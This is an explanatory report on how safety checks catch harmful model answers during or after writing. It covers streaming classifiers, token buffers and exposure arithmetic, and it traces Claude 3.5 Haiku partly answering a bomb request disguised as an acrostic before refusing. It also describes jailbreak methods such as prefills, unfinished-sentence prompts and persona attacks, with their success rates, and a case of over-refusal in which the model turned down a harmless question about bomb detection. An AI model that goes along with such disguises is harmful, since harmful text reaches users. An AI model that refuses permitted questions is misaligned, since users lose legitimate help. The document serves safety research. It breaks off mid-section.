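# Language models that check their own output: how harmful answers are recognised and stopped after writing has begun

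## How a model writes an answer and where a safety check can act

A large language model is a program that continues text. It writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and before each new token it processes the whole conversation so far, including its own unfinished answer. Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests, but some users get round the training by wording or encoding a request so that its meaning is not obvious. The model may then start to answer. After a sentence or two, the answer itself makes the harmful subject clear, and the model or another program monitoring the text can recognise it. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model that the company Anthropic released in 2024, once began such an answer and refused only after it had written enough to make the subject clear.

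Once a model has begun writing a harmful answer, a developer's options for stopping it depend on how the model generates text and when the user sees it.

### One token after another

Hugging Face's *Chat templates* explains that a chat is a single sequence of tokens that the model continues. Special formatting tokens mark who is speaking, and the ones that open the model's turn make up the assistant header. If a programmer leaves out the header, the model may carry on writing the user's message instead of replying to it.

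Write $x$ for the prompt and $y_1, y_2, \dots$ for the tokens of the answer. At step $t$ the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary,

$$P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}),$$

the software picks one, appends it to the sequence, and runs the model again for step $t+1$.

A model can use the words it has already written as evidence. Suppose the prompt hides the name of a dangerous substance in a puzzle, and the model solves the puzzle and writes the name as token 15. When the model computes token 16, its input includes the name written out, whereas at token 1 the name was still hidden. The model's earlier words can also work against safety, because a compliant opening makes a compliant continuation more likely.

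A model can write that it should not have answered, but the generation loop does not remove earlier tokens. They stay in the sequence, and on the user's screen if the service has already displayed them. Taking text back requires either special training or a server that withholds text until a check is complete.

### Refusal training, prefills and probes

In refusal training, developers show the model harmful requests paired with refusals, and adjust the model until refusals become likely. The refusals used in training nearly always decline in their first words. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, call the result shallow because the model's tendency to refuse is strong right after the assistant header but weakens further into the answer.

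Zhang and colleagues tested this with prefills. A prefill is text that someone places at the start of the model's answer as if the model had written it. Prefills began as a formatting tool. A programmer who wants data in the JSON format can prefill an opening brace so that the model gives the data without an introduction, and Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* recommends this use. But an attacker can also prefill the opening of a harmful answer. When Zhang and colleagues prefilled 25 tokens of a harmful answer, refusal rates on a standard set of harmful requests fell from nearly 100% to below 10%.

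Anthropic has since stopped accepting prefills on its own service for Claude 4.6 and later models, according to Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), a release note from a maker of software for AI agents. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware can still use them. Researchers can too, and prefills give them a convenient way to start a model partway through a harmful answer, at whatever point they choose, and watch what it does next.

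Some checks look past the words to the model's internals. At every token, each layer of the model produces a long list of numbers, the hidden state, from which the later layers work out the next token. A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads one such list. If $v$ is the hidden state, the probe computes

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot v + c),$$

where $w$ is a list of weights, $c$ is a constant and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1, so that $p$ can serve as a probability of harm. Researchers fit $w$ and $c$ on examples that they have labelled harmful or harmless, and leave the model itself alone. The sum costs next to nothing compared with computing a token. An accurate probe is good evidence that the information is present in the hidden state in a simple form. Whether the model makes any use of it in choosing its next word is a separate matter, and the probe's accuracy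 does not settle it.

### Why services stream

Most chat services stream their answers, showing each token while the model is still writing, to shorten the wait for the first words. NVIDIA's *Working with Streaming Output* gives timings for 20 requests to OpenAI's GPT-4o, in which the first token arrived after an average of 0.55 seconds with streaming and 3.68 seconds without. The test was tiny and used what NVIDIA calls a very basic script, but a gap is expected because, without streaming, the user sees nothing until the model has finished the whole answer.

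Streaming an answer makes it harder to keep harmful text from the user, because the service shows the text as the model writes it. A service that waits for the whole answer can discard it before the user sees any of it.

### Four places for a check

| Where the check acts | What it can read | Who can do the checking |
|---|---|---|
| On the prompt | The request only | The model itself, by refusing; a probe on its hidden states; a separate classifier |
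| During writing | The answer so far, usually with the request | The model itself, by breaking off; a probe; a separate classifier |
| On a finished draft | The whole answer | The same model, when software asks it to judge the draft; a separate classifier |
| Just before delivery | Text that the model has written and the user has not yet seen | Usually a separate classifier; a probe can also do it |

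Checking the prompt takes the least computation, and when the check correctly identifies a harmful request, the model writes no harmful text. But the check has to predict what the answer will contain. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) gives the example of a harmless question about the toxicity of pesticides, where the answer turns into a synthesis route after several paragraphs. Checking the question could not have caught this. Nor could it catch a jailbreak, a way of prompting that gets a model to do what its developers trained it to refuse, if the jailbreak's meaning becomes clear only once the model starts to answer.

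While a model is writing, each new token adds to the evidence a safety check can use. *FreoStream* (2026) describes the usual scheme for a separate guard, which at each step takes the request, the answer so far and the newest token, and returns a verdict (safe or unsafe) and an action (continue or block). Anthropic's commercial service uses streaming classifiers, second models that read the answer as it is written. According to Anthropic's developer guidance, *Handle streaming refusals*, answers interrupted by these classifiers have ended with the stop reason "refusal" since Claude 4. *Kelp* (2025) develops a type of guard that needs less computation because it reuses the hidden states the model has already computed, and it runs in parallel with the writing.

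A checker can judge a finished draft more easily because it can assess the whole answer and doesn't have to guess how a sentence will end. But if the service has been streaming the answer, that judgement comes late. Zhang and colleagues criticise most separate guard models for flagging harmful text only after the model has finished writing, when the text may already have reached the user.

The check just before delivery takes place between the server and the user's screen. Microsoft's *Content filtering* described a default mode for its Azure OpenAI service in 2024 in which the server collects a stretch of the answer, runs its classifiers on it, and then releases or blocks it. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes the same default, along with an alternative mode that sends text at once, scans it in the background, and blocks only what comes after the scan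 has found something. The size of the stretch varies between designs. *SentGuard* (2026) releases an answer sentence by sentence, while *ADTGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) checks each token before it goes out. The default in OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking* holds the complete answer until it has passed every check, so the check before delivery is also the finished-draft check.

When a model works as an agent, there are more points where a safety check can act. Microsoft lists two for its current service: the instruction the agent sends to a tool and the data the tool sends back.

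### Counting the harmful tokens that get out

Four numbers determine how much harmful text a user sees before a check takes effect. Each is a count of tokens:

- $h$: how many tokens the model has written when the harm starts
- $d$: how many it has written when the detector fires
- $s$: how many more it writes before the server manages to stop
- $b$: how many of the newest tokens the server holds back from display at any moment

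When the stop takes effect the model has written $d+s$ tokens. The last $b$ of them never left the server, and the first $h$ were harmless. The user has therefore seen

$$\max(0,\; d + s - h - b)$$

harmful tokens. This is simple bookkeeping, with no theory behind it.

Suppose an answer turns harmful at $h=40$, a detector fires at $d=55$, and the server needs $s=5$ more tokens to stop. If the service displays each token immediately, $b=0$ and the user sees $55+5-40=20$ harmful tokens. The recognition delay, $d-h$, accounts for 15 of these and the slow stop for 5. If the server holds back 32 tokens, the sum is $-12$ and the user sees none. At 80 tokens a second, this buffer delays the first word by $32/80=0.4$ seconds, after which the text appears at its normal speed. A buffer of 20 tokens would have been enough here, with a delay of a quarter of a second, but an operator has to choose $b$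 without knowing how late the detector will be on the next attack.

$s$ should be small, but in a real system a software fault can make it large. When Anthropic invited outsiders to attack an early version of its classifiers, one participant seemed to have beaten them. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, traced the result to a fault in the surrounding software, which had let participants receive up to 128 tokens after the classifier raised its flag. With $s=128$, the user in the example sees 143 harmful tokens, or 111 with the 32-token buffer, even though the detector is just as good as before.

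Checking in large pieces increases $d$. NVIDIA's software checks pieces of 200 tokens by default. A check that waits for a full piece cannot fire before token 200, so if harm starts at token 40, a service that displays text immediately exposes at least 160 harmful tokens. Holding each piece until it passes reduces that to zero but makes the user wait 2.5 seconds at the start. For its faster mode, which has no buffer, Microsoft promised a warning within about 1,000 characters of the offending content, or roughly 250 tokens at the usual rule of thumb of four characters per English token.

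The hardest number to determine is $h$. Lenin and colleagues define the onset of harm as the first character of the earliest span that makes the answer unsafe. If an answer restates the question, adds a caveat and then gives a procedure, the onset is where the procedure begins. People can mark that point with reasonable confidence once the answer is finished, but it is often unclear while the model is writing, because half a sentence about how to make a compound may become a refusal, a textbook overview or a recipe. The count also treats all tokens alike, although twenty tokens of preamble to a recipe do less harm than twenty that contain the one step a reader was missing. The formula is therefore most useful for comparing designs and is a poor measure of damage.

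### Attack success rate and over-refusal

Researchers mostly report results for whole attempts or requests rather than for individual tokens. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that obtain harmful content despite the defence. The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that are refused or blocked. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) counts partial refusals as well as full ones, which seems right for checks that act during writing, because their typical false alarm cuts off a good answer partway through.

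A system can achieve a perfect attack success rate of zero by refusing everything, or a perfect over-refusal rate of zero by refusing nothing. Nor does a high over-refusal rate imply that a model is safe. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 open-weight models and found practically no correlation between over-refusal and harmful compliance, the share of toxic prompts that draw an unsafe answer ($r=-0.032$). On one set of prompts, Llama-3-8B refused 11.12% of the harmless ones and gave unsafe answers to 0.30% of the toxic ones, while DeepSeek-R1-7B refused 0.26% and gave unsafe answers to 29.71%. Airavata-7B did badly on both measures, with 40.70% and 11.70%, and Qwen-2.5-7B did well on both, with 0.80% and 0.16%.

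That result compares different models. A single detector does trade earlier detection against false alarms, because the operator has to pick a threshold, the score at which the detector fires. A lower threshold catches more attacks sooner, which reduces $d$ and therefore the exposure, but it also fires on more of the ambiguous half-sentences that would have turned out harmless. *SentGuard* raises this problem with guards that judge every token, and therefore checks whole sentences, which delays the alarm somewhat but produces fewer false ones.

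Because most traffic is harmless, even a check with a low false-alarm rate can stop more harmless answers than harmful ones. Suppose one request in a thousand is harmful, and a check wrongly stops 1% of harmless answers. Out of a million requests, it would stop 9,990 harmless answers and at most 1,000 harmful ones.

Over-refusal and attack success rates also depend on the test prompts. In *When LLM Defenses Backfire*, the same defences over-refused more on XSTest, which includes harmless prompts that sound risky, than on prompts from Open Assistant. An attack success rate applies only to the attacks tested. For checks that act midway, it also depends on whether the testers counted an attempt that yielded 20 harmful tokens before the stop as a successful attack or a successful defence.

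## Claude 3.5 Haiku: a disguised request recognised after the answer began

Researchers at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a nonsense phrase whose initials spell "bomb", and asked it to put the initials together and explain how to make the object they name. The model wrote the decoded word, then a 13-word sentence that named some ingredients without quantities. In the next sentence, which began with "However", it declined to give detailed instructions. This answer is hard to count as either a successful attack or a successful defence. When the researchers asked the same question in plain words, the model refused from its first token.

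Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced the computation behind each stage of this answer to find out why the model did not refuse at the start or as soon as it had written the word, and what finally triggered the refusal.

### Features and attribution graphs

A transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models, has two kinds of layers: multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers, which process the information at a single token, and attention layers, which move information between tokens. Each attention layer contains many attention heads, and each head gives every earlier token a weight and copies information mainly from the tokens with the highest weights.

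The neurons in MLP layers are hard to interpret because a single neuron usually has many unrelated functions. Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a substitute, called a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce what the MLP layers compute. It has 30 million units, called features, only a few of which are active at any one token. Many features respond to something a person can name, such as a word, a topic, a kind of request or the end of a sentence. The researchers labelled each feature by reading passages that activate it.

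An attribution graph maps how the features active on one prompt led to one output token. Each node is a feature at a particular token. The edge from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ has the value

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \, w_{s \to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the activity of the source and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of the connection on that prompt. Apart from a constant, a target's input is the sum of its incoming edges, so the graph gives each source a definite share of the credit. The full graph is too large to read, so the researchers remove the weak parts and group features with similar roles by hand.

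To keep the arithmetic this simple, the method copies the attention weights from the original model and treats them as constants. A graph can therefore show that information passed from one word to another, but not why an attention head attended there. The transcoder also doesn't reproduce the original model's output exactly, so the method adds the difference back as an error node, which influences other nodes but has no interpretation.

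In a harmless example, Haiku completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to promote "Austin". This is only a hypothesis about Haiku itself, because the graph describes the substitute model. To test it, the researchers replaced the activity of the Texas features inside Haiku with that of features for California, and Haiku answered "Sacramento". Lindsey and colleagues give most weight to results like this, where the model's words change, because some effects of an intervention on other features match the graph by construction.

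### What the plain request activates

Haiku's refusals usually begin with "I", so the researchers traced the model's processing of the plain request backwards from that token. An opening "I" also indicates refusal in some other models. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) reports that in Llama-3.1-8B, "I" begins the large majority of refusals and almost no compliant answers.

In the plain request, the word "bomb" activated features for bombs and weapons. Those features and the word "make" activated features for making a bomb, which in turn activated features for requests about dangerous weapons. These request features, together with features that mark the text as a user's request to an assistant, activated a cluster for harmful requests and refusals, and that cluster promoted "I".

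Haiku's refusals often depend on a combination of this kind. The model refuses to write an advertisement for cleaning with two household products that give off a toxic gas when mixed, although it will advertise either product alone. Lindsey and colleagues found that features for particular dangers feed into broader features for harmful requests. When they trained a transcoder only on pretraining text, the general writing a model first learns from, it had very few refusal features. They suggest that a model learns about kinds of harm during pretraining and that safety training later connects this knowledge to refusal. If that is right, a disguise can work by preventing the model from combining the parts of a dangerous request into the form that safety training connected to refusal.

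### Spelling the word without the concept

The attribution graph suggests that Haiku had not worked out the subject of the request when it wrote the decoded word as its first output. Separate groups of features picked out the initials of separate words in the phrase, and each group raised the probability of outputs with its letter in the right place. Their effects added up at the output and made "BOMB" the most likely result. But they never combined into a feature for bombs, so the features for harmful requests were not activated.

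The model's spelling mistakes fit this account. Haiku nearly always got the first three letters right, but had roughly a 10% chance of misspelling the rest. The researchers were also surprised that a cluster of features for the letter B did not promote the correct word. These errors are easier to explain if the model was assembling letters than if it had already identified a familiar word and was writing it down.

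The claim that no bomb concept formed depends on the researchers not having found one, and the transcoder could have missed it. In the same study, they found that when Haiku wrote rhyming couplets, features for the rhyme word were sometimes active before the line began, which shows that the model can select a word well in advance and that the method can detect this. But they found such features in only about half of the poems, and could not tell whether the model had not planned the others or the transcoder had missed the planning.

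Before the answer began, two features that seem related to harmful requests or refusals were faintly active around the assistant header, at about 2% of their level on the plain request. A less specific feature, often associated with refusals, reached 30% of its level on the plain request. This activity was not enough to produce a refusal.

### The word alone was not enough

After writing "BOMB", Haiku had nothing left to decode, but it still did not refuse and went on to write "To make a bomb". Lindsey and colleagues built graphs for these tokens and found mostly copying and grammar, with no strong path towards a refusal.

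An attribution graph includes only active features, so it cannot show why a refusal feature stayed inactive. The researchers therefore looked directly at feature activity on the decoded word. They found two plausible features related to harmful requests or refusals. One was active at about 30% of its maximum on the plain request, and the other at about 10%.

Their explanation is that the model had not connected the bomb to the request for instructions. Features for bombs and for a how-to question were active, but features for making a bomb were not. To connect the two, attention heads would have had to bring the request for instructions forward from the user's message to the decoded word. In the plain question, "make" and "bomb" are two words apart, but in the disguised request, "bomb" appeared only after the user's message had ended.

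To test this, the researchers activated one of the "make a bomb" features on the decoded word, at ten times the strength it later reached in the model's own sentence. The features for harmful requests became active, and the model could then refuse immediately. The researchers also tried features that respond to "bomb" in more general contexts, over a range of strengths. These raised the probability of an immediate refusal from almost nothing to 6% at most, although they sometimes made the model refuse earlier, before the next sentence.

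The contrast is good evidence that refusal in this model depends on the specific combination and that the topic alone has little effect. It is weaker evidence that the missing combination caused the delay in the unaltered model, because a feature at ten times its natural strength may have effects it would not normally have. The intervention produced a refusal only when the researchers let the attention weights change in response, so the feature affects refusal partly through attention.

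### Refusal against the rest of the sentence

Haiku next wrote "To make a bomb", which joined "make" with "bomb", the combination missing until then, and restated the user's request in plain words. Two "making a bomb" features that had been active on the plain request were now active on the word "bomb" in the answer, at roughly 80% of their earlier level.

The model still did not refuse straight away. After the restatement, it had about a 5% probability of writing "I" and then refusing. One word later, it had a 56% probability of starting to name the first ingredient, while about 30% of completions avoided naming it, for instance by referring to unspecified substances that the model said it would not describe. Once the model had begun to name an ingredient, it would almost certainly continue the list until it reached a full stop or a comma. The researchers found this by examining each plausible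 alternative token at each later position.

These percentages are for one exact prompt. When the researchers replaced one word of the nonsense phrase with another starting with the same letter, the model was highly likely to refuse right after the restatement.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, attributes the delay partly to features that promote correct grammar and consistency with what the model has already written. These features are useful in nearly every other answer. They presumably reflect the training text, in which writers seldom stop mid-sentence to take back what they were saying.

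The model began its refusal after the full stop, with the word "However". In the graph for that word, the features for harmful requests, which the model's own words about making a bomb had activated, combined with "new sentence" features that respond to full stops. Some other refusal features suppressed "However" and promoted "I", which would have begun a more direct refusal.

Lindsey and colleagues then set the "new sentence" features to zero. With the attention weights frozen at their original values, the model mostly stopped writing "However" and refused directly, but with the weights free to change, it continued to comply. If these features only selected a contrasting word like "However", letting the attention weights change should not have removed the refusal. The results suggest that the features also affect which earlier tokens the attention heads read from, and that the refusal depended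 on this. An attribution graph treats attention as fixed, so it leaves out what may be the most important step in the late refusal.

Lindsey and colleagues noticed that, across many prompts, the model stores important information on punctuation marks and line breaks. For example, features for harmful requests are often active on the line breaks between a user's message and the answer. The end of a sentence could therefore be a point where the model combines information from the sentence, as well as a point where it can change direction without breaking the grammar. The experiments do not distinguish between these two explanations.

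The model wrote nine words between "bomb" in the restatement and the full stop, including all of the ingredients. The "making a bomb" features had therefore become active before the model named any ingredient. If harm starts with the first ingredient, a check that read those features could in principle have fired with no recognition delay. The researchers did not build such a check, so the study does not show how often it would have interrupted a harmless answer about bombs.

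### A thinner disguise and a different refusal

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (April 2025), a collection of informal notes, includes a follow-up by Brian Chen and Jack Lindsey. They wrote the word "bomb" with spaces between its letters and asked Haiku how to make one. The model refused at once. Chen and Lindsey chose this prompt as a halfway point between the plain request and the acrostic, and they expected the refusal to have the same cause as it did for the plain request.

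In the new graph, the letters did combine into the concept of a bomb, and the bomb features fed directly into the features for harmful requests. But the graph contained no features specific to making a bomb, and the word "make" contributed very little. This suggested that Haiku would still refuse if "make" were replaced with "detect". Chen and Lindsey tried this, and Haiku refused the harmless question too, saying that it did not provide advice about creating explosives.

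| How the word "bomb" appears | Question about making one | Question about detecting one |
|---|---|---|
| Written plainly | Refused | Answered with safety advice |
| Hidden in the initials of a phrase | Partly answered, then refused | Answered |
| Spelled with spaces between the letters | Refused | Refused |

Refusing the question about detection is over-refusal, and the spacing seems to have caused it. Further tests on the model's outputs confirmed that spacing out the letters made refusal more likely than it was for an ordinary question. A disguise can therefore make a model either less or more likely to refuse. The acrostic kept the model from recognising the danger in time, while the spaced letters made even a safety question look like something to refuse.

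Chen and Lindsey could not establish why Haiku refuses the request written in spaced-out letters. The general bomb feature cannot be the whole reason, because it is more active on the plainly worded question about detection, which Haiku answers. Tracing back from the features for harmful requests led mostly to error nodes. They speculate that spaced-out letters resemble jailbreaks the model learned to refuse in training, but they found no feature for obscured text that would support this.

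Surface wording can also trigger refusals in other models. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) reports that a Qwen model refused 59% of harmless prompts with alarming wording, although a harmfulness probe scored these prompts at 0.23, compared with 0.98 for harmful ones.

The mistaken refusal also showed how much the opening of a sentence constrains the rest of it. Chen and Lindsey built a graph for the word "creating" in Haiku's reply. It suggests that the model combined the concept of a bomb with a tendency, set up by the refusal's first words, to name something that it would refuse to do. Creating a bomb fits that slot better than detecting one. They tested the explanation with two strong interventions:

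- When they suppressed the features for saying "bomb", activity in the features for saying "making" fell to 1% of its original level. The sentence now declined to help with identifying or detecting specific people or groups, which Haiku does refuse to do.
- When they suppressed the features for an assistant refusing, the features for saying "making" fell silent. The sentence now ended with "bomb detection", an accurate description of the question but not something that Haiku normally refuses.

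The pressure to finish a sentence consistently therefore does not specifically push the model towards harm. In the acrostic case, it led the model to finish a sentence that complied with the request, and here it led the model to complete a refusal with a false description of what the user wanted.

### How far the tracing can be trusted

The jailbreak study explains one prompt on one model. Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published cases are successes selected from a larger number. According to Anthropic, understanding the graph for a prompt of only tens of words took a few hours of human effort. The study shows that a refusal can be delayed in this way, but it does not estimate how often that happens.

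The labels on features are another source of error, since they depend on which examples a researcher sees. In the April follow-up, some features looked specific to making bombs only because the published examples came from too narrow a collection of texts. One of them also responded to usernames and computer code containing the word "bomb". A feature labelled as responding to harmful requests reached 78.8% of its activation on its top example when given a direct question about making a bomb, and 78.2% when given a question that only asked what a notorious manual contains. Anthropic asks readers to treat these notes like preliminary results that a colleague shares at a lab meeting.

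Disguised text is particularly hard to analyse with this method, because a transcoder reproduces the model best on text like its training data, where scrambled or encoded words are unusual. Anthropic's researchers tried to trace Haiku's refusal of a request for malware with jumbled letters, but nearly all the nodes on the jumbled words were error nodes, and the researchers could not find where the refusal came from. The acrostic was easier to analyse, perhaps because it consists of ordinary English words.

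The treatment of attention leaves the largest gap, because both of the study's main explanations depend on it. It would have taken attention to connect "bomb" with the request for instructions, and attention also determined whether the full stop led to a refusal. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, developed a way to examine this. Before normalisation, the score that an attention head gives to an earlier token is roughly

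$$x_q^\top W x_k,$$

where $x_q$ is the hidden state at the current token, $x_k$ is the hidden state at the earlier one, and $W$ is a matrix of fixed weights belonging to the head. Each hidden state is approximately a sum of features, so the score splits into a sum of terms, one for every pair of features. The largest terms show what drew the head to that token. In a multiple-choice question, for instance, Kamath and colleagues found heads drawn to features that mark a correct answer, and they changed Haiku's choice by moving those features to a wrong option.

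Kamath and colleagues did not return to the jailbreak, and they leave the question of how models bind a thing to its attributes to future work. Their method would also have difficulty with the jailbreak, where the puzzle is why the model failed to connect two pieces of information. Earlier tokens compete for a head's attention, so explaining why the head did not attend to one of them requires finding what drew it to other tokens or lowered that token's score. The researchers have no automatic way to identify the inhibitory effects.

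Transcoder quality has been a problem in attempts to use attribution graphs on a larger scale. *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (2026) compares clean and attacked versions of 30 prompts. In the model's first six layers, how much an attack rerouted the graph's paths predicted the attack's success moderately well ($r=0.461$). Extending the analysis to 16 layers changed other results considerably. One measure of an attack's effect correlated only weakly with its six-layer version ($r=0.315$), and another had almost no correlation ($r=0.014$).

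### Late refusals in other models

Late refusals are easier to study than the mechanism behind them, because researchers can look for them without tracing any features. Kim, Park and Choi (2026), in *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models*, tested models from the Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 families on harmful requests written either as complete questions or as unfinished sentences that the model had to continue. Every model gave harmful answers more often to the unfinished sentences, and refusals mostly appeared after the model had finished the sentence.

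In this experiment, the harmful subject was visible from the start, and the models usually refused the complete question. The delay must therefore have had a different cause from the decoding problem in the acrostic, and the unfinished sentence is the obvious candidate. The work usefully complements the Haiku study, where slow recognition and the pressure to finish a sentence occurred together.

*Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Language Models* (Kim, Park and Choi, 2025), an earlier workshop paper, gives figures for individual models on 210 questions. When the questions were complete, no instruction-tuned model produced harmful text in more than 13% of its answers. The figures below are for the more effective of two kinds of unfinished sentence. The last column is calculated from the other two.

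| Model | Harmful with no refusal | Harmful, then refused | Share of harmful starts that ended in refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 46% | 13% | 22% |
| EXAONE-3.5-2.4B | 32% | 21% | 40% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 41% | 26% | 39% |
| Qwen3-4B | 12% | 30% | 71% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 4% | 26% | 87% |

Like Haiku, Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B usually switched to a refusal after a harmful start. The other three models more often continued the harmful answer. A model can thus refuse at a sentence boundary, though many models do not. A test that counted every answer ending in a refusal as safe would have missed most of the harmful text from Gemma-3-4B.

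Kim and colleagues (2026) also looked for a mechanism. They identified neurons whose activity correlates with sentence-ending punctuation and strengthened them in Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B. Doubling the neurons' activity produced more immediate refusals and fewer harmful answers, while quadrupling it made the models write unrelated text. These results fit the idea that ending a sentence helps a refusal to start. However, Kim and colleagues acknowledge in their workshop paper that the interventions never produced a truly abrupt refusal and that the selected neurons may have other functions.

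Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, studied the competition between continuing and refusing through attention heads. They kept the harmful request the same and placed a compliant opening phrase either inside the user's message or at the start of the model's answer, as a prefill. With the phrase in the user's message, Llama-2-7B-Chat produced no harmful answers on three standard sets of requests. With the phrase at the start of the answer, the attack success rate reached 16% on one set and 58% on another.

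Deng and colleagues then switched off individual heads. They call a head a safety head if switching it off made attacks more successful, and a continuation head if it made them less successful. On the set with the 58% baseline, switching off three safety heads raised the attack success rate to 75%, switching off three continuation heads lowered it to 44%, and switching off three random heads left it at 58%. Because the heads are defined by their effects, the experiment was almost certain to find both kinds. The comparison with random heads is more informative because it shows that a few heads have an unusually large influence.

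Deng and colleagues asked each of the two models they tested to judge whether requests were harmful. Switching off safety heads in Llama-2-7B-Chat reduced the share of harmful requests it identified from 89% to 51.5%, so these heads seem to help it recognise harm. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct the share stayed at 97.1%, and the heads seem to help carry out the refusal instead. Haiku's answer also suggests that recognising harm and refusing are separate steps, since its "making a bomb" features were active for several words before it refused. The attack tests by Deng and colleagues could have missed later refusals, because they let the models write only 32 tokens and scored the answers by matching rules.

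A required answer format may compete with refusal in much the same way as grammar does. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* examines Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B on hazardous questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. A tendency to refuse builds up gradually through the models' layers when the questions are open-ended, but when they are multiple-choice, the models settle on a letter in their middle layers in all three subjects.

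A model's tendency to continue a harmful answer rather than refuse depends partly on its training. In their workshop paper, Kim and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse complete harmful questions. When they then tested it on the more effective kind of unfinished sentence, only 1% of its answers were harmful with no refusal, but another 42.4% began with harmful text and refused afterwards. The training had taught the model to refuse but not to interrupt itself. When they trained the model on unfinished sentences instead, harmful answers almost disappeared. Another Llama model, which its developers had hardened by disturbing its hidden states during training, also produced almost none.

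The success with unfinished sentences did not carry over well to a wider test. In the 2026 paper, Kim and colleagues used nine kinds of unfinished sentence and trained a Llama model to break off abruptly on some of them. The model improved clearly on one kind it had trained on, changed little on the others, and became more vulnerable on most of the new kinds. The same training made Qwen3-4B refuse sooner when it did refuse, but its text deteriorated and attacks on it succeeded more often. Kim and colleagues think this happened because the training forced Qwen3-4B to refuse explicitly, whereas it tends to handle such prompts by steering the sentence towards a safe meaning.

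## What a model's internal state shows before the first word

Before Claude 3.5 Haiku began answering the acrostic, its features for harmful requests were barely active. The disguise worked at first because the model had not recognised the harm, which this report calls missing recognition. A disguise could also weaken the effect of recognition on refusal even though the model still recognised the harm, which would be unused recognition.

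A probe that measures harmfulness from the prompt alone should give different results under the two explanations. If the model doesn't recognise that a disguised request is harmful, the request should score about as low as a harmless one, and the score should rise only when the answer makes the subject clear. If the model recognises the harm but doesn't act on it, the request should score nearly as high as an undisguised one, while a separate measure of refusal drops. In the second case, a check on the prompt that takes little compute could catch the request before the model writes anything. In the first, a check on the same model's hidden states has to wait for the answer.

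### Separating harmfulness from refusal

Testing these predictions requires separate measures of harmfulness and refusal, and early work had only one. Researchers usually find a direction in the hidden states by subtracting averages,

$$v = \bar h_{\text{harmful}} - \bar h_{\text{harmless}},$$

where each $\bar h$ is the mean hidden state over a set of requests, at a chosen token and layer. The further a new hidden state points along $v$, the stronger the signal. Adding $v$ to the hidden states while the model runs, which researchers call steering, tests whether the signal affects the output. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) reports that removing one such direction made chat models answer harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Since the direction came from comparing harmful requests with harmless ones, many researchers also used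 it to measure harmfulness.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, showed that hidden states at the last token of the user's message grouped by whether the request was harmful, while those at the last formatting token before the answer grouped by whether the model was about to refuse. A harmful request that the model went on to answer therefore resembled other harmful requests at the earlier token and requests that models accept at the later one.

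To check that the two directions do different things, Zhao and colleagues followed each harmless request with a question about whether it could cause harm, to which the model could answer "Certainly" or "No". Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction mostly left it at "No". A reader of an online summary of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* objected that a model which truly refused would decline to answer the question. The reply conceded that the refusal direction may only promote words that are typical of refusals. "No" was also the correct answer, so the fact that it mostly stayed the same is weak evidence. The change to "Certainly" is stronger evidence, because it shows that the harmfulness direction affects the model's judgement of a request.

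Zhao and colleagues measured the harmfulness and refusal signals separately and found that jailbreaks generally suppressed the refusal signal, while some types left the harmfulness signal high. On Qwen2, a detector based on the harmfulness signal correctly classified 75% of the successful jailbreaks that relied on persuasion, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate guard model. Qwen2 therefore answered most of these prompts even though its internal state marked them as harmful.

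### Which disguises hide the harm

Earlier studies disagreed about whether a model still represents a request as harmful when a jailbreak succeeds. A 2023 study by Zou and colleagues, described in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2026), found that the model did so in 90% of successful jailbreaks, but it covered only two types of jailbreak. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, tested 25 types with 352 harmful requests on four models and found that most of the effective types weakened the model's internal signal that a request was harmful.

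However, the size of the drop did not track how often a method succeeded. Hiding the request among unrelated writing tasks produced some of the largest drops, but one such method worked in only 30% to 63% of attempts, depending on the model. On Qwen 14B, giving the model an evil persona lowered the signal much less and worked 97% of the time. Ball and colleagues suggested that the model might detect the harm without triggering refusal, or that its tendency to follow instructions might override refusal.

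Another problem is that Ball and colleagues took their main measurement at the tag that closes the user's message, a position that *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* had linked to the decision to refuse. Some of the drop in "harmfulness" may therefore have been a drop in refusal. They knew of this risk and repeated the analysis with an average over all tokens of the prompt. The pattern was similar, but the drops were smaller in three of the four models.

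In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured both signals in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B under three types of attack, using the token positions that Zhao and colleagues had identified. They also built a harmfulness direction for answers from hidden states averaged over the first 32 tokens.

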